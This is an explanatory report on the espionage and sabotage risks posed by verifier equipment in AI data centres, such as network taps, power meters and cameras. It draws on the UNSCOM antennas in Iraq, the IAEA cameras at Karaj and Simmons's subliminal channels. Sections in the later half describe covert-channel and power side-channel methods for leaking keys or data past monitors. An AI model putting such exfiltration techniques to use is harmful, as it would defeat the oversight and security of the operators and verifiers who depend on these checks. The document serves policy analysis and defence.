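# Espionage and sabotage risks from verifier equipment in AI data centres

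## What verifier equipment is and why operators fear it

Governments may one day agree to limit advanced AI, for example by testing every large model for weapons-related abilities before release or by not training models beyond a certain scale. A state that keeps such an agreement while its rival cheats may end up worse off, so each will want to check on the other. Most of what needs checking happens inside data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which companies train and run AI models. Satellite photographs of these buildings do not show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Several research groups have therefore proposed putting monitoring devices inside data centres. Verifier equipment is any hardware in or beside a data centre that produces evidence for the party doing the checking.

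In the hardest case, a rival state asks to install its own hardware next to the computers that hold another country's most valuable models. The host country must consider that the device might copy secrets, help an enemy pick targets or damage the facility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods led by researchers at the think tank RAND, warns that without strong precautions such a device could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. There is no known case of one state installing such equipment in a rival's AI data centre.

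### Who checks whom

The operator is the company that runs the inspected data centre, together with the state behind that company. Technical papers call it the Prover because it tries to prove, perhaps falsely, that it has kept the rules. The verifier, which checks this claim, could be an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, or the other signatory, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's arsenals.

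Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that under a reciprocal agreement each state is both verifier and verified. A government's intelligence officers would like the devices in a rival's data centres to record as much as possible, while its own AI companies would like the devices in theirs to record almost nothing, and the same treaty has to cover both. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use identical designs. A government that demands a more intrusive device abroad would have to accept the same device at home.

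Verifiers may want to bring in their own hardware because it is hard for them to trust AI chips to report on themselves. Some chips already have security features that might let them sign a record of what they ran, but the operator controls the chip and an untrusted company may have designed it. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. If the chip's security turns out to be flawed, fixing it may require replacing the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million leading chips would cost about $120 billion. A separate device can be much simpler. Manufacturers can make it on older production lines that are easier for both sides to oversee, and technicians can add some versions to chips already in use. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of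 focused work to design, build and deploy, compared with several years for new features inside the chips. The estimate of several months looks optimistic given the prototypes that exist so far.

### Where the devices would sit

The basic unit of an AI data centre is the accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need. Several accelerators share a server, servers stand in racks, and a large cluster connects 100,000 accelerators or more. East-west traffic between the machines carries the intermediate results that accelerators exchange while they work on one model together. North-south traffic connects the cluster to the outside world and carries customers' requests and the answers to them. Requests arrive encrypted at a router on the edge of the site. A gateway behind the router removes that layer of encryption, and an internal network passes the readable data to the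 servers.

A network tap copies the data travelling along one of these cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every north-south link, preferably just behind the gateway, where the traffic has already been decrypted. This makes the evidence easy to use, but it also sends the operator's readable data through a device in which the verifier has an interest. If the operator also encrypts its internal links, the tap can record the encrypted data while the operator keeps the keys for later. Taps at this boundary are meant to stop an operator from smuggling out the results of secret work, but they do not directly stop the work itself. For that, Baker and colleagues suggest taps deeper inside the data centre, between racks, servers or even single accelerators, which would log a random sample of the data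 exchanged there. Deeper taps can provide more evidence about the computation, but they also sit closer to the model.

Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. They are not designed to read data, though they might do so unintentionally. The verifier uses their measurements to estimate how much computing the machines did and to check whether the operator's declared work accounts for all of it. For example, if a declared training run should have kept the cluster busy for 60 days but the operator reports 80, the extra 20 days need an explanation. So would power readings that are too high for the declared work, or a pattern of power use that does not fit it.

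Cameras and seals guard everything else. Seals, and enclosures that show visible damage when opened, reveal whether anyone has interfered with a device or a server, and the verifier uses cameras to spot new cables and unexplained visits. The other equipment depends on these safeguards. Cankaya and colleagues say that their taps work only if no other channel leads out of the building, and they leave it to others to ensure this.

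The verifier also needs somewhere to examine the evidence. A trusted cluster is a small set of computers for this purpose, which each side guards against the other. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and secures the machines so that it can trust their results, while the operator controls the room and restricts what leaves it. Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral data centre that the parties build and maintain together, where neither can read the data.

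### Hash, commitment and challenge

Most of these proposals use a cryptographic technique to avoid giving the verifier the operator's data. The technique is easiest to understand through a small example.

A customer asks a model to summarise a contract, and the summary leaves the data centre through a tapped cable. A processor attached to the tap computes a hash of the summary, which is a short string, commonly 64 characters long. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash or to write a second text with the same hash. The verifier receives the hash, while the summary stays in the operator's storage.

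That hash serves as a commitment. The verifier has learned nothing about the contract, but the operator can no longer change its account of what passed through the cable at that moment. Three weeks later, the verifier picks this hash from its list and issues a challenge, a demand that the operator produce the data behind it. The operator sends the summary, the customer's request and the model to the trusted cluster, which hashes the summary again and compares the result with the commitment. If the two match, the cluster runs the model on the request again (re-execution) to check whether it produces the same summary.

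Suppose the operator had actually been sending out part of a secret model labelled as a contract summary. If it produces the true data, re-execution gives a different result, and if it produces an innocent summary, the hash does not match. It could refuse to answer, but Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat refusal itself as a violation. The verifier does not need to challenge every record, because an operator that cannot predict which ones will be chosen has to keep them all in order.

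This method has weaknesses. A hash hides only data that is hard to guess, so a verifier who suspects that a message was the word "yes" can hash that word and compare the results. Cryptographers prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the data before hashing it. Re-execution is also less exact than the example suggests, because the same model can give slightly different results between runs. Finally, hashing protects the data only if the device sends out nothing but hashes, and an operator that can't monitor the cable has to take that on trust.

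### The transparency-security tradeoff

The operator's fear resembles a problem in arms control theory. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other complies, but that monitoring also reveals things an enemy could use. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring can show compliance without revealing too much. Often no such level exists, and the states keep arming even though both would have preferred a deal. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examine.

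How much security a state loses by disclosing information depends on how sensitive the information is, how specific the disclosure is, and what its rival already knows from intelligence.

Some information about a data centre is much more sensitive than the rest. Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring which AI chips a party owns and declaring how it uses them. A list of chips and sites might help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A declaration of use covers the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the methods behind it, and a rival who obtains those has the product itself. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will run secret work on AI hardware. They advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other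 sensitive equipment, so that inspectors visiting the facilities do not see it.

The value of what a verifier would learn also depends on what it already knows. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 leading chips, but might miss smaller ones. It also cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. An operator therefore gives away little by confirming the address of a very large data centre. It may give away more by revealing what the machines are computing. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying and hacking can give a state reliable, continuous knowledge of all the computation in a rival's data centres.

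Much of the information that the verifier cannot get for itself is the information that the operator most wants to keep secret. Neither side can do much about that, but they can choose how specific the disclosure is. A full copy of the traffic, a list of hashes and a "pass" or "fail" from a trusted cluster can all help answer the same question, but they reveal very different amounts of information. Harack and colleagues describe an ideal system that would prove compliance and leak nothing else, but they concede that no real system will achieve this. The remaining leak matters less if the device is harmless in every other respect, but a hidden radio in a sensor could transmit the very data that an agreement to share only hashes was meant to protect.

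### Where things stood in December 2026

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven call for on-site inspectors, five for tamper-proof cameras, and four for monitoring devices outside the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a regime with all of these, backed by the option of switching a facility off, could keep monitored data centres from breaking the rules. But they assess only technical feasibility, setting aside questions of law, commerce and sovereignty, and do not consider whether operators would allow the equipment into their facilities.

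The hardware lags behind the proposals. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested. A year later, Cankaya and colleagues had a detailed design and a software simulation but had not built a device. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. The researchers note that other engineers have built similar traffic filters that run at full speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

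No known agreement requires verifier equipment, and the closest existing practices involve friendly partners. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute worked with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test AI confidentially, using security features inside chips. In late 2026, after Washington tightened its export rules for AI chips, Singapore's prime minister said his government could help the United States check how companies in Singapore deploy the chips, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. The article mentions no monitoring devices, and Singapore has a clear reason to cooperate because it wants to keep buying the chips.

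The United States and China have begun talks on much less intrusive matters. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents and to hold what Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the two sides would advance it in Shenzhen, where Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims he listed were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgment in control and set up the incident channel. Inspection was not among them. It remains unclear whether the dialogue held its own formal session by the deadline.

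The US and China reached an understanding in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent announced it on television, and no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. Verifier equipment in data centres would be of limited help in monitoring it. Harack and colleagues judge that five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, but expect only limited progress on AI-enabled weapons.

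Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which leaves little room for a treaty with inspectors. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected incident notification at most, not comprehensive rules. One of them, the technology analyst Paul Triolo, thought even this channel would last only if the two sides could protect the sensitive information passing through it.

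## Judging the risk from past cases

There is no record of verifiers misusing their equipment in AI data centres, so an operator has to judge the risk from other fields, mostly arms control, where states have let outsiders install cameras, relays and sensors at sites they would rather have kept private. The most serious case was in Iraq in the 1990s.

### Hidden antennas in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check most of this disarmament. From 1993 UNSCOM set up a remote monitoring system that grew to cover more than 300 weapons plants and research sites. At first the equipment recorded video and electricity use on tapes, which inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect. In March 1996 Iraq agreed to let radio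 transmitters send the pictures to Baghdad through relay stations, so inspectors could watch distant sites almost live.

Three years later the journalist Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who installed and maintained the relay stations were intelligence operatives (Gellman, 1999). He wrote that they had hidden antennas in the stations to pick up microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These links send a narrow beam from hilltop to hilltop that aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting, so a receiver on the ground near an important link was very valuable. Hardly any of the traffic concerned banned weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

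The United States was already getting other intercepts through UNSCOM, and UNSCOM's leaders knew. In 1996 Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired the commission, allowed inspectors to carry commercial radio scanners into Iraq. They recorded coded messages from the security forces that both hid Iraq's weapons and guarded Saddam Hussein. In 1998 the United States took over the operation and replaced the scanners with automatic receivers that relayed the messages to its National Security Agency (NSA). According to a January 1999 Washington Post article, which Klevnas reproduced for a mailing list in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, the United States gave UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy whatever it considered relevant to the search for weapons. It kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise the Iraqi government. UNSCOM could not tell whether it was getting everything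 relevant. At one point its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at the raw material.

US officials confirmed the scanner operation and said that its purpose was to help UNSCOM and that anything else they learned was a bonus. They never confirmed the hidden antennas. Gellman's account of those relied on documents and on government employees who would not be named. A week before his article appeared, a State Department spokesman had dismissed talk of American espionage inside UNSCOM as propaganda for Saddam Hussein. When Gellman asked about the antennas, the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat a categorical denial. A White House spokesman told CBS News (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*) that everything the United States had done was meant to support UNSCOM.

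Ekeus did not believe the story about the antennas. He told Gellman that the relay stations stood in the open on Iraqi soil and that Iraqi counterintelligence agents took them apart all the time, so they would have noticed any part that did not belong. This is a serious objection. But if Gellman's sources were right, the agents missed the antennas despite those inspections, so data centre operators may not be able to rely on opening a device to find hidden parts. However, an extra antenna is presumably easier to hide in a radio relay, which needs antennas anyway, than in a thermometer.

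Some circumstantial evidence supports Gellman's account. UNSCOM's technical staff noticed bursts of radio transmission from the ground whenever American U-2 spy planes flew over, and could not trace the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that the Americans were running a listening operation from the UN headquarters there. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and asked the NSA to explain, but got no answer. These incidents suggest that somebody was transmitting secretly, but they do not connect the transmissions to the relay stations.

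One of Gellman's sources said the United States wanted a channel hidden from UNSCOM because it did not want to depend on "a multinational body that might or might not continue to operate". Officials had considered the damage that exposure would do to arms control, but went ahead because they thought the intelligence was valuable and discovery was unlikely. A verifier in an AI data centre could easily reason the same way.

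Information leaked through people as well as through equipment. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA had told Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, about the antennas so that UNSCOM staff would not get in the way. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. In a UN oral history interview in 2000, he said a lot of what UNSCOM learned went back to governments through the staff they had lent. He saw no simple way to prevent this, because most experts on ballistic missiles work for national security establishments. Iraq also spied on UNSCOM. A senior Iraqi defector said his government had been paying one of UNSCOM's translators, and Duelfer was certain it had paid at least one other person on the UN payroll.

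Duelfer also described how Iraq limited what the cameras could film. Its officials accepted cameras that covered a facility but not the area outside it. In 1994 UNSCOM wanted to film traffic through a distant gate. The camera's cable could not reach that far, so the inspectors proposed a telephoto lens. The Iraqis objected that the lens would capture what lay beyond the gate, and offered instead to move the gate and the wall closer to the camera. A data centre operator has similar options, such as moving sensitive work out of a device's reach.

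#### What happened to the inspections

Inspections in Iraq had already stopped when the first detailed stories about the eavesdropping appeared in January 1999. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* records that Iraq banned weapons inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and that the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes. The stories made it harder to send UNSCOM back. Springer noted in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Russia was already calling for the commission's abolition and that the new charges could strengthen such calls. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

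Iraq complained for years that foreign powers were using the inspectors as cover for espionage. The United States and UNSCOM replied that they had to use intrusive methods because Iraq was hiding weapons programmes. Gellman concluded that both sides were telling the truth. An operator's complaints about a verifier's equipment can therefore be correct even if the operator is breaking the rules.

The UN tried to fix the weaknesses the affair had exposed. The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999) recommended that the UN set specifications for all monitoring equipment installed in Iraq, even the power units, and buy new monitoring technology independently. Governments could give intelligence to the inspectors, but the inspectors were not to give any in return. UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid. The organisational plan for UNMOVIC (UN, 2000) made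 most staff UN employees, whose contracts forbade them to take instructions from any government.

Duelfer was not convinced that this last change would help. UNSCOM's own contracts had already forbidden staff to share information without permission, and he was sure that many did so anyway. If he suspected someone on loan, he could ask their government to take them home within days. But dismissing a UN employee required proof that would survive an appeal, and the evidence was often a defector's word.

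### The cameras at Karaj

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had four cameras in a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, where Iran made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021 Iran suspended the more intrusive inspections it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The cameras kept recording, but Iran would hand over the footage only if the parties restored the deal.

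On 23 June 2021 somebody attacked the workshop. Iran called it sabotage, blamed Israel and removed the cameras. In an October letter quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*, Iran told the IAEA that it had no legal duty to let inspectors install new cameras, and that it was investigating whether "the terrorists" had used the agency's cameras to carry out the attack. According to AFP's *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack* (2021), the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, "categorically" rejected the idea in a report. He later called it "simply absurd", and Daily Sabah (2021) noted that Iran had offered no evidence.

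The accusation was possible in principle. A camera inside a workshop records where the machines stand and when people come and go, which would be useful to a saboteur. But the agency was not receiving the footage at the time, so the cameras could have helped only if they contained a hidden transmitter or if someone in Iran had gained access to the recordings. Iran produced no evidence of either.

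The IAEA, accused of misusing the four cameras, in turn accused Iran of withholding footage from them. Iran did not let the agency examine the removed cameras until September, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports. Footage from one camera, which could have shown what the workshop had been making, was missing. Iran said that the attack had destroyed the camera. Grossi doubted that the footage had simply vanished, according to Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished* (2021), while an Iranian nuclear official quoted in Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site* disputed the agency's version.

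The dispute about replacements lasted until mid-December. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran broke a September arrangement with the agency by refusing to admit the inspectors. Grossi flew to Tehran in November but left without a deal, warning that the agency was close to losing "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what Iran had made and where it was. Three weeks later, the two sides agreed that Iranian security and judicial officials could analyse a sample camera and its technical documents while agency inspectors watched (IAEA, 2021). Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021) reported that Iran began its examination on 19 December and that the agency was to install the new cameras before the end of the month. Grossi said that other countries also routinely check cameras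 before installation. A later section covers the longer procedures that nuclear inspectors have for such checks.

The arrangement worked for a while, and Iran even accepted additional cameras at two new workshops. But in June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran, and Iran disconnected 27 cameras in retaliation, as the Arms Control Association reported. About 40 remained, according to TRT World's *UN warns of 'fatal blow' to nuclear deal* (2022). The disconnection should not be counted as a result of the spying claim. By then the agency had already permanently lost some data, and the IAEA (2022) told its members that it could therefore no longer fully reconstruct Iran's production of two important centrifuge parts since February 2021.

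### Ten bits from a missile silo

The suspicions in Iraq and at Karaj were about extra parts or extra uses. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that a sensor with no extra parts could leak secrets through the feature that made its reports trustworthy.

*The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998) describes a plan that the United States considered around 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. An enemy who knew which silos were occupied could aim only at those. Sensors in the silos would report whether a missile was present. The Soviet Union would accept the reports only if it could be sure that the Americans had not forged them, so each report had to carry a digital signature, a number that the sensor computes from the message with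 a secret key. Changing the message makes the signature invalid. The Americans wanted to read every message before it left, to make sure that it contained only the agreed report.

This bargain is less fair than it looks, because in many signature schemes the signing device picks a random number each time, so the same message has many valid signatures. Whoever designed the device can replace the random choice with a deliberate one. Suppose that a sensor in silo 613 has been designed to reveal its location. It signs the message "occupied" repeatedly, with a new random number each time, until the last ten binary digits, or bits, of the signature encode the number 613. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, enough to identify any of the 1,000 silos. The sensor needs about 1,000 attempts on average, which is very little work for a computer. The Americans read the message, check the signature and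 find both in order. The final bits look random, as they do in an ordinary signature.

Simmons called such a hidden link a subliminal channel, meaning a covert channel inside the part of a message that is supposed to prove where the message came from. The first ones he found could carry only a couple of bits per message, but a sensor that reports regularly can spread a silo number over several reports. Later signature schemes had room for a couple of hundred bits in one signature.

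*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, which Simmons presented in 1983, describes the general problem through two accomplices in separate cells. The warden lets them exchange letters provided that he can read them. They know he hopes to trick them with a forged letter, so they insist on authenticating what they write. He agrees because he can still read the text, and they hide their escape plan in the authentication. In the silo scheme, the Americans are in the warden's position. In an AI data centre, the operator would be in that position, monitoring the reports of a device it does not fully trust.

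The amount that leaks this way is tiny compared with an AI model's weights, which fill many billions of bits. But an encryption key is often only 256 bits long, so a device that hid ten bits in each report could leak one in 26 reports. A device can also hide information in a hash if it picks a random number to mix in, because it can then choose among many valid results. Cryptographers have since developed ways to take this choice away from the device.

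### Nvidia's H20 and the location of chips

An ordinary commercial AI chip has already caused a dispute of this kind. In July 2025 the US government said that it would again let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to fit American export rules. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to get into the chip or control it. The regulator pointed to calls by American politicians for tracking features in exported chips, but published no technical evidence that the H20 had any. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and that building them in would help hackers. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

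The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have required exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip cannot be more than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This reveals roughly where the chip is but nothing about what it computes. To a Chinese buyer, however, the chip is communicating with a foreign server on behalf of a foreign government, and the buyer has to trust that the exchange does nothing else.

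Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate from the chips, and most were in the packaging. The report therefore did not support the charge against the H20, but it is unlikely to have reassured officials in Beijing. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location-checking software. Buyers may accept an optional program more readily than a compulsory feature, but it is much less useful against smugglers, who will not install it.

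### How far the record supports the fear

Iraq is the only case that comes close to proven misuse, and even there the evidence is stronger for the scanners than for the antennas. The United States admitted that it kept intelligence gathered in an operation carried out under UNSCOM's cover, but disputed that this was misuse. The claims about the Karaj cameras and the H20 remain unproven. Simmons found the design flaw in the silo sensor in time, and there is no sign that anyone ever used it against the United States.

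An operator cannot infer a low risk from the single well-documented case in several decades, because such a count includes only the operations that came to light. The antennas, if they existed, became public because officials talked to a journalist, after the United States had stopped using them. An operator would do better to ask what a particular device could gather and whether a rival would want that information badly enough to risk exposure. Rivals probably would take that risk with the devices proposed for AI data centres.

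An accusation can interrupt monitoring even if it is never proven. Iran never had to prove that the cameras at Karaj had helped the saboteurs, yet the workshop went without them for about six months. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from real suspicion, because Iran had been cutting back inspections since February and refusing the cameras gave it something to bargain with. China likewise had reasons to steer its companies towards Chinese chips, regardless of what was inside the H20. Outsiders cannot tell whether an operator honestly fears a device or wants it gone because it works. In an AI data centre, a six-month gap would leave time for three 60-day training runs in a row.

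## Listing what each device could reveal or damage

A camera, a power meter and a network tap give a rival very different opportunities, so for each device an operator needs to know what the device can observe, how a hidden function could get that information out of the building, and what the device could break.

### Three kinds of secret

The most obvious thing to steal is content, which includes the model's weights, the data and code used to make it, and whatever customers type into it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, describes the weights of a leading model as the product of hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. The weights fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or read them out over the telephone. Ideas for better training methods are also content, but an engineer can remember them.

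Keys and credentials are the encryption keys, passwords and signing keys that protect everything else. They contain very little data and are valuable only for the access they give.

Patterns are facts about the data centre's activity, such as where it is, what kind of work it does and when, and how much capacity it has. An observer can often work these out without reading any data. For example, if a cluster runs at full power for two months and then its power use drops sharply, it has probably just finished training a model, which a rival government would want to know before the model is announced.

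### How long a theft would take

The larger a secret is, the faster a hidden link must be to carry it in a given time. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a link that carries a million bits per second (1 Mbit/s) would need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to send it. The figures below are illustrative calculations of this kind, not measurements of any real device.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 Mbit/s | At 1 kbit/s | At 0.1 bit/s |
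|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (1 terabyte) | 8 trillion | 93 days | about 250 years | about 2.5 million years |
| Program code (100 kilobytes) | 800,000 | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes | 93 days |
| Encryption key | 256 | under a thousandth of a second | a quarter of a second | 43 minutes |
| A position on Earth, to about 10 metres | 43 | under a thousandth of a second | a twentieth of a second | 7 minutes |

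An ordinary 100-gigabit link at the edge of the data centre could carry the same terabyte in 80 seconds. Limiting a device to a thousand bits per second therefore protects an operator's weights very well but does almost nothing to protect its keys. Even a link that carries one bit every ten seconds would leak a key in less than an hour.

The protection for weights also has gaps. A thousand devices that each leak a thousand bits per second leak 1 Mbit/s in total, so the limit has to apply to all the equipment together. A thief may need only a compressed copy of the model, and a copy a quarter of the size takes a quarter of the time to leak. If the verifier already has an encrypted copy of the weights, stealing the key can be as useful as stealing the weights. Limits on cables also don't stop data from leaving on a device that stores it and is later taken out of the building for repair, and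 a pocket-sized device can hold a terabyte.

### The devices compared

| Device | What it can observe | How information could get out | What it could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap with a passive splitter | Everything on the cable, sometimes including weights | Hidden signals in its reports; a concealed radio | Very little, though the splitter weakens the signal |
| Device in the data path | Everything on the cable | As for the tap, and also through the operator's own traffic | It can drop, delay or corrupt data |
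| Power sensor | Patterns; with very frequent readings, perhaps keys and other data | Fine detail in the readings | Nothing if it clips around the cable; the power supply if the current runs through it |
| Camera, microphone or radio sensor | Layout, staff and screens; sound and radio emissions from machines | Images, recordings or alarms | Little directly, but it can help an attacker choose a target |
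| Analysis computer | Complete weights; samples of code and user data | Results, their timing and deliberate faults; storage that leaves the site | The operator's reputation, through a false result |
| Licence or lock | Which chips are running, and when | Requests for new licences | It can stop every chip it controls |

### Taps and devices in the data path

The simplest tap has two parts, a splitter and a box behind it. In the splitter, the glass cores of two optical fibres touch, so some of the light in the first fibre crosses into the second. The splitter contains no electronics. The operator has to worry about the box, which turns the light back into bits and hashes them.

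The data the box can read depends on which cable it is on. Just behind the gateway, it can read customers' requests and the model's answers. On a cable that feeds a group of a few hundred accelerators, it can also read the files the operator loads, including the model's weights whenever the operator starts a new model there. Encrypting the traffic would help, but Harack and colleagues noted in 2025 that most AI hardware could not yet encrypt its fastest links, although Nvidia was about to change that.

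*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete monitoring system, describes several ways a malicious box could get data out. The box could hide data in the light pulses that carry its hashes over optical fibre to the verifier, by varying their exact timing or slightly changing their wavelength, while every hash remains correct. Engineers call this a covert channel, a hidden way of sending information through a link meant for another purpose. The box could also get data past the building's defences without using the fibre, or the verifier could recruit an inspector or a guard.

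A tap could also hide stolen data in precise timestamps, much as the silo sensor could have done with its signatures. If a tap reports the time it saw a message to the billionth of a second, nobody can check the last few digits, so the tap could replace them with stolen bits. The taps in the draft therefore send no timestamps. Instead, the operator and the verifier each record when a hash arrives.

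A device in the data path can read as much as a tap, and traffic must pass through it to reach its destination. Some verification schemes need such a device to block covert channels, since a dishonest operator could hide signals in the packet headers of its outgoing traffic or in the gaps between packets. The device removes these signals by standardising the headers and gaps. A malicious device could instead add its own signals. It would need no link back to the verifier, because the operator's traffic would carry the stolen data out to the internet, where an accomplice could collect it.

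### The power side channel

Unlike a tap, a power meter has no direct access to the data, but its readings still contain traces of the computation because the power a chip draws depends on what it is computing. A physical effect that lets an observer infer secrets is called a side channel.

Confidential computing does not remove the risk from power meters. Its security features keep data encrypted outside the processor and stop other software from reading it, even software that belongs to the machine's owner. On Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) widely used for AI, the data arrives encrypted, but once the chip has decrypted it, "everything runs in plaintext inside the GPU", according to Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential computing software. In this mode the H100 switches off its internal performance counters, because an attacker could use them as a side channel, but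 a meter outside the chip can still measure its power consumption.

Harack and colleagues report that someone who measures a GPU's power draw about 1,000 times per second can extract data from the GPU even when it uses confidential computing. Their source is Jacob Lagerros's talk at the Paris AI Security Forum in February 2025. He does not seem to have published a written version, so other researchers can't check what data he recovered, how quickly, or from how large a system. If each reading revealed one bit, which is probably an overestimate, the leak would be 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, an attacker could extract a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second but would need centuries to extract the weights of a large model.

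It is also unclear whether the talk described a side channel or a covert channel. In a side channel, an observer infers secrets from the ordinary behaviour of the operator's untampered software. A covert channel relies on planted software that deliberately varies the chip's power draw to send data to the meter. To use a covert channel, a verifier would therefore need planted software on the operator's system as well as a power meter.

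The question matters because Harack and colleagues say in another footnote of the same report that even detailed power readings from inside a data centre do not yet reliably show what kind of work the machines are doing. The two statements are compatible if the leak needs planted software, or if it reveals fragments of data but not the nature of the job. Methods for classifying the work may also have improved since then. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI model distinguished training from ordinary use and estimated a model's size. However, it used power draw, temperature, memory use and other readings, and a power meter alone would provide less information.

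Published experiments support the general worry better than they support any particular figure. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) showed that small GPUs, the kind used outside data centres, leak the weights of the neural networks they run. Attacks of this type pick up the chip's electromagnetic emissions and can require 15 million recordings, collected over ten days. They also work on tensor cores, which do most of the AI arithmetic in a modern GPU, if the probe is close to the chip. *Energon* (2025) used power and temperature readings to study transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, and found no earlier work on stealing such models from GPUs in this way. *GateBleed* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025) presented an attack on AI privacy that exploits a feature that saves energy by cutting power to idle parts of an accelerator.

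None of this shows that a meter on a rack could copy a leading model, whose weights are spread over many chips that all draw power at once. Keys and patterns look like more realistic targets. In August 2026, *PowerHooK* (Oberhuber, Unterguggenberger and colleagues) presented a power attack on AMD's confidential computing technology, which protects work on ordinary processors. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that another attack, TEE.Fail, extracts secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia's confidential computing technology encrypts the messages between processor and GPU but leaves some information about the message queue readable, according to the security analysis *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

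Detailed power readings are also useful for verification, so operators cannot simply ban them. *ShadowScope* (2025) uses side-channel signals to check that a GPU ran the intended program. A version with the checks built into the chip slowed the GPU by 4.6 per cent on average. A reading detailed enough to confirm one program can presumably help a spy recognise another. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to extract data from readings that the meter has added up or averaged, a safeguard discussed in a later section. Those readings still show roughly how much computing took place.

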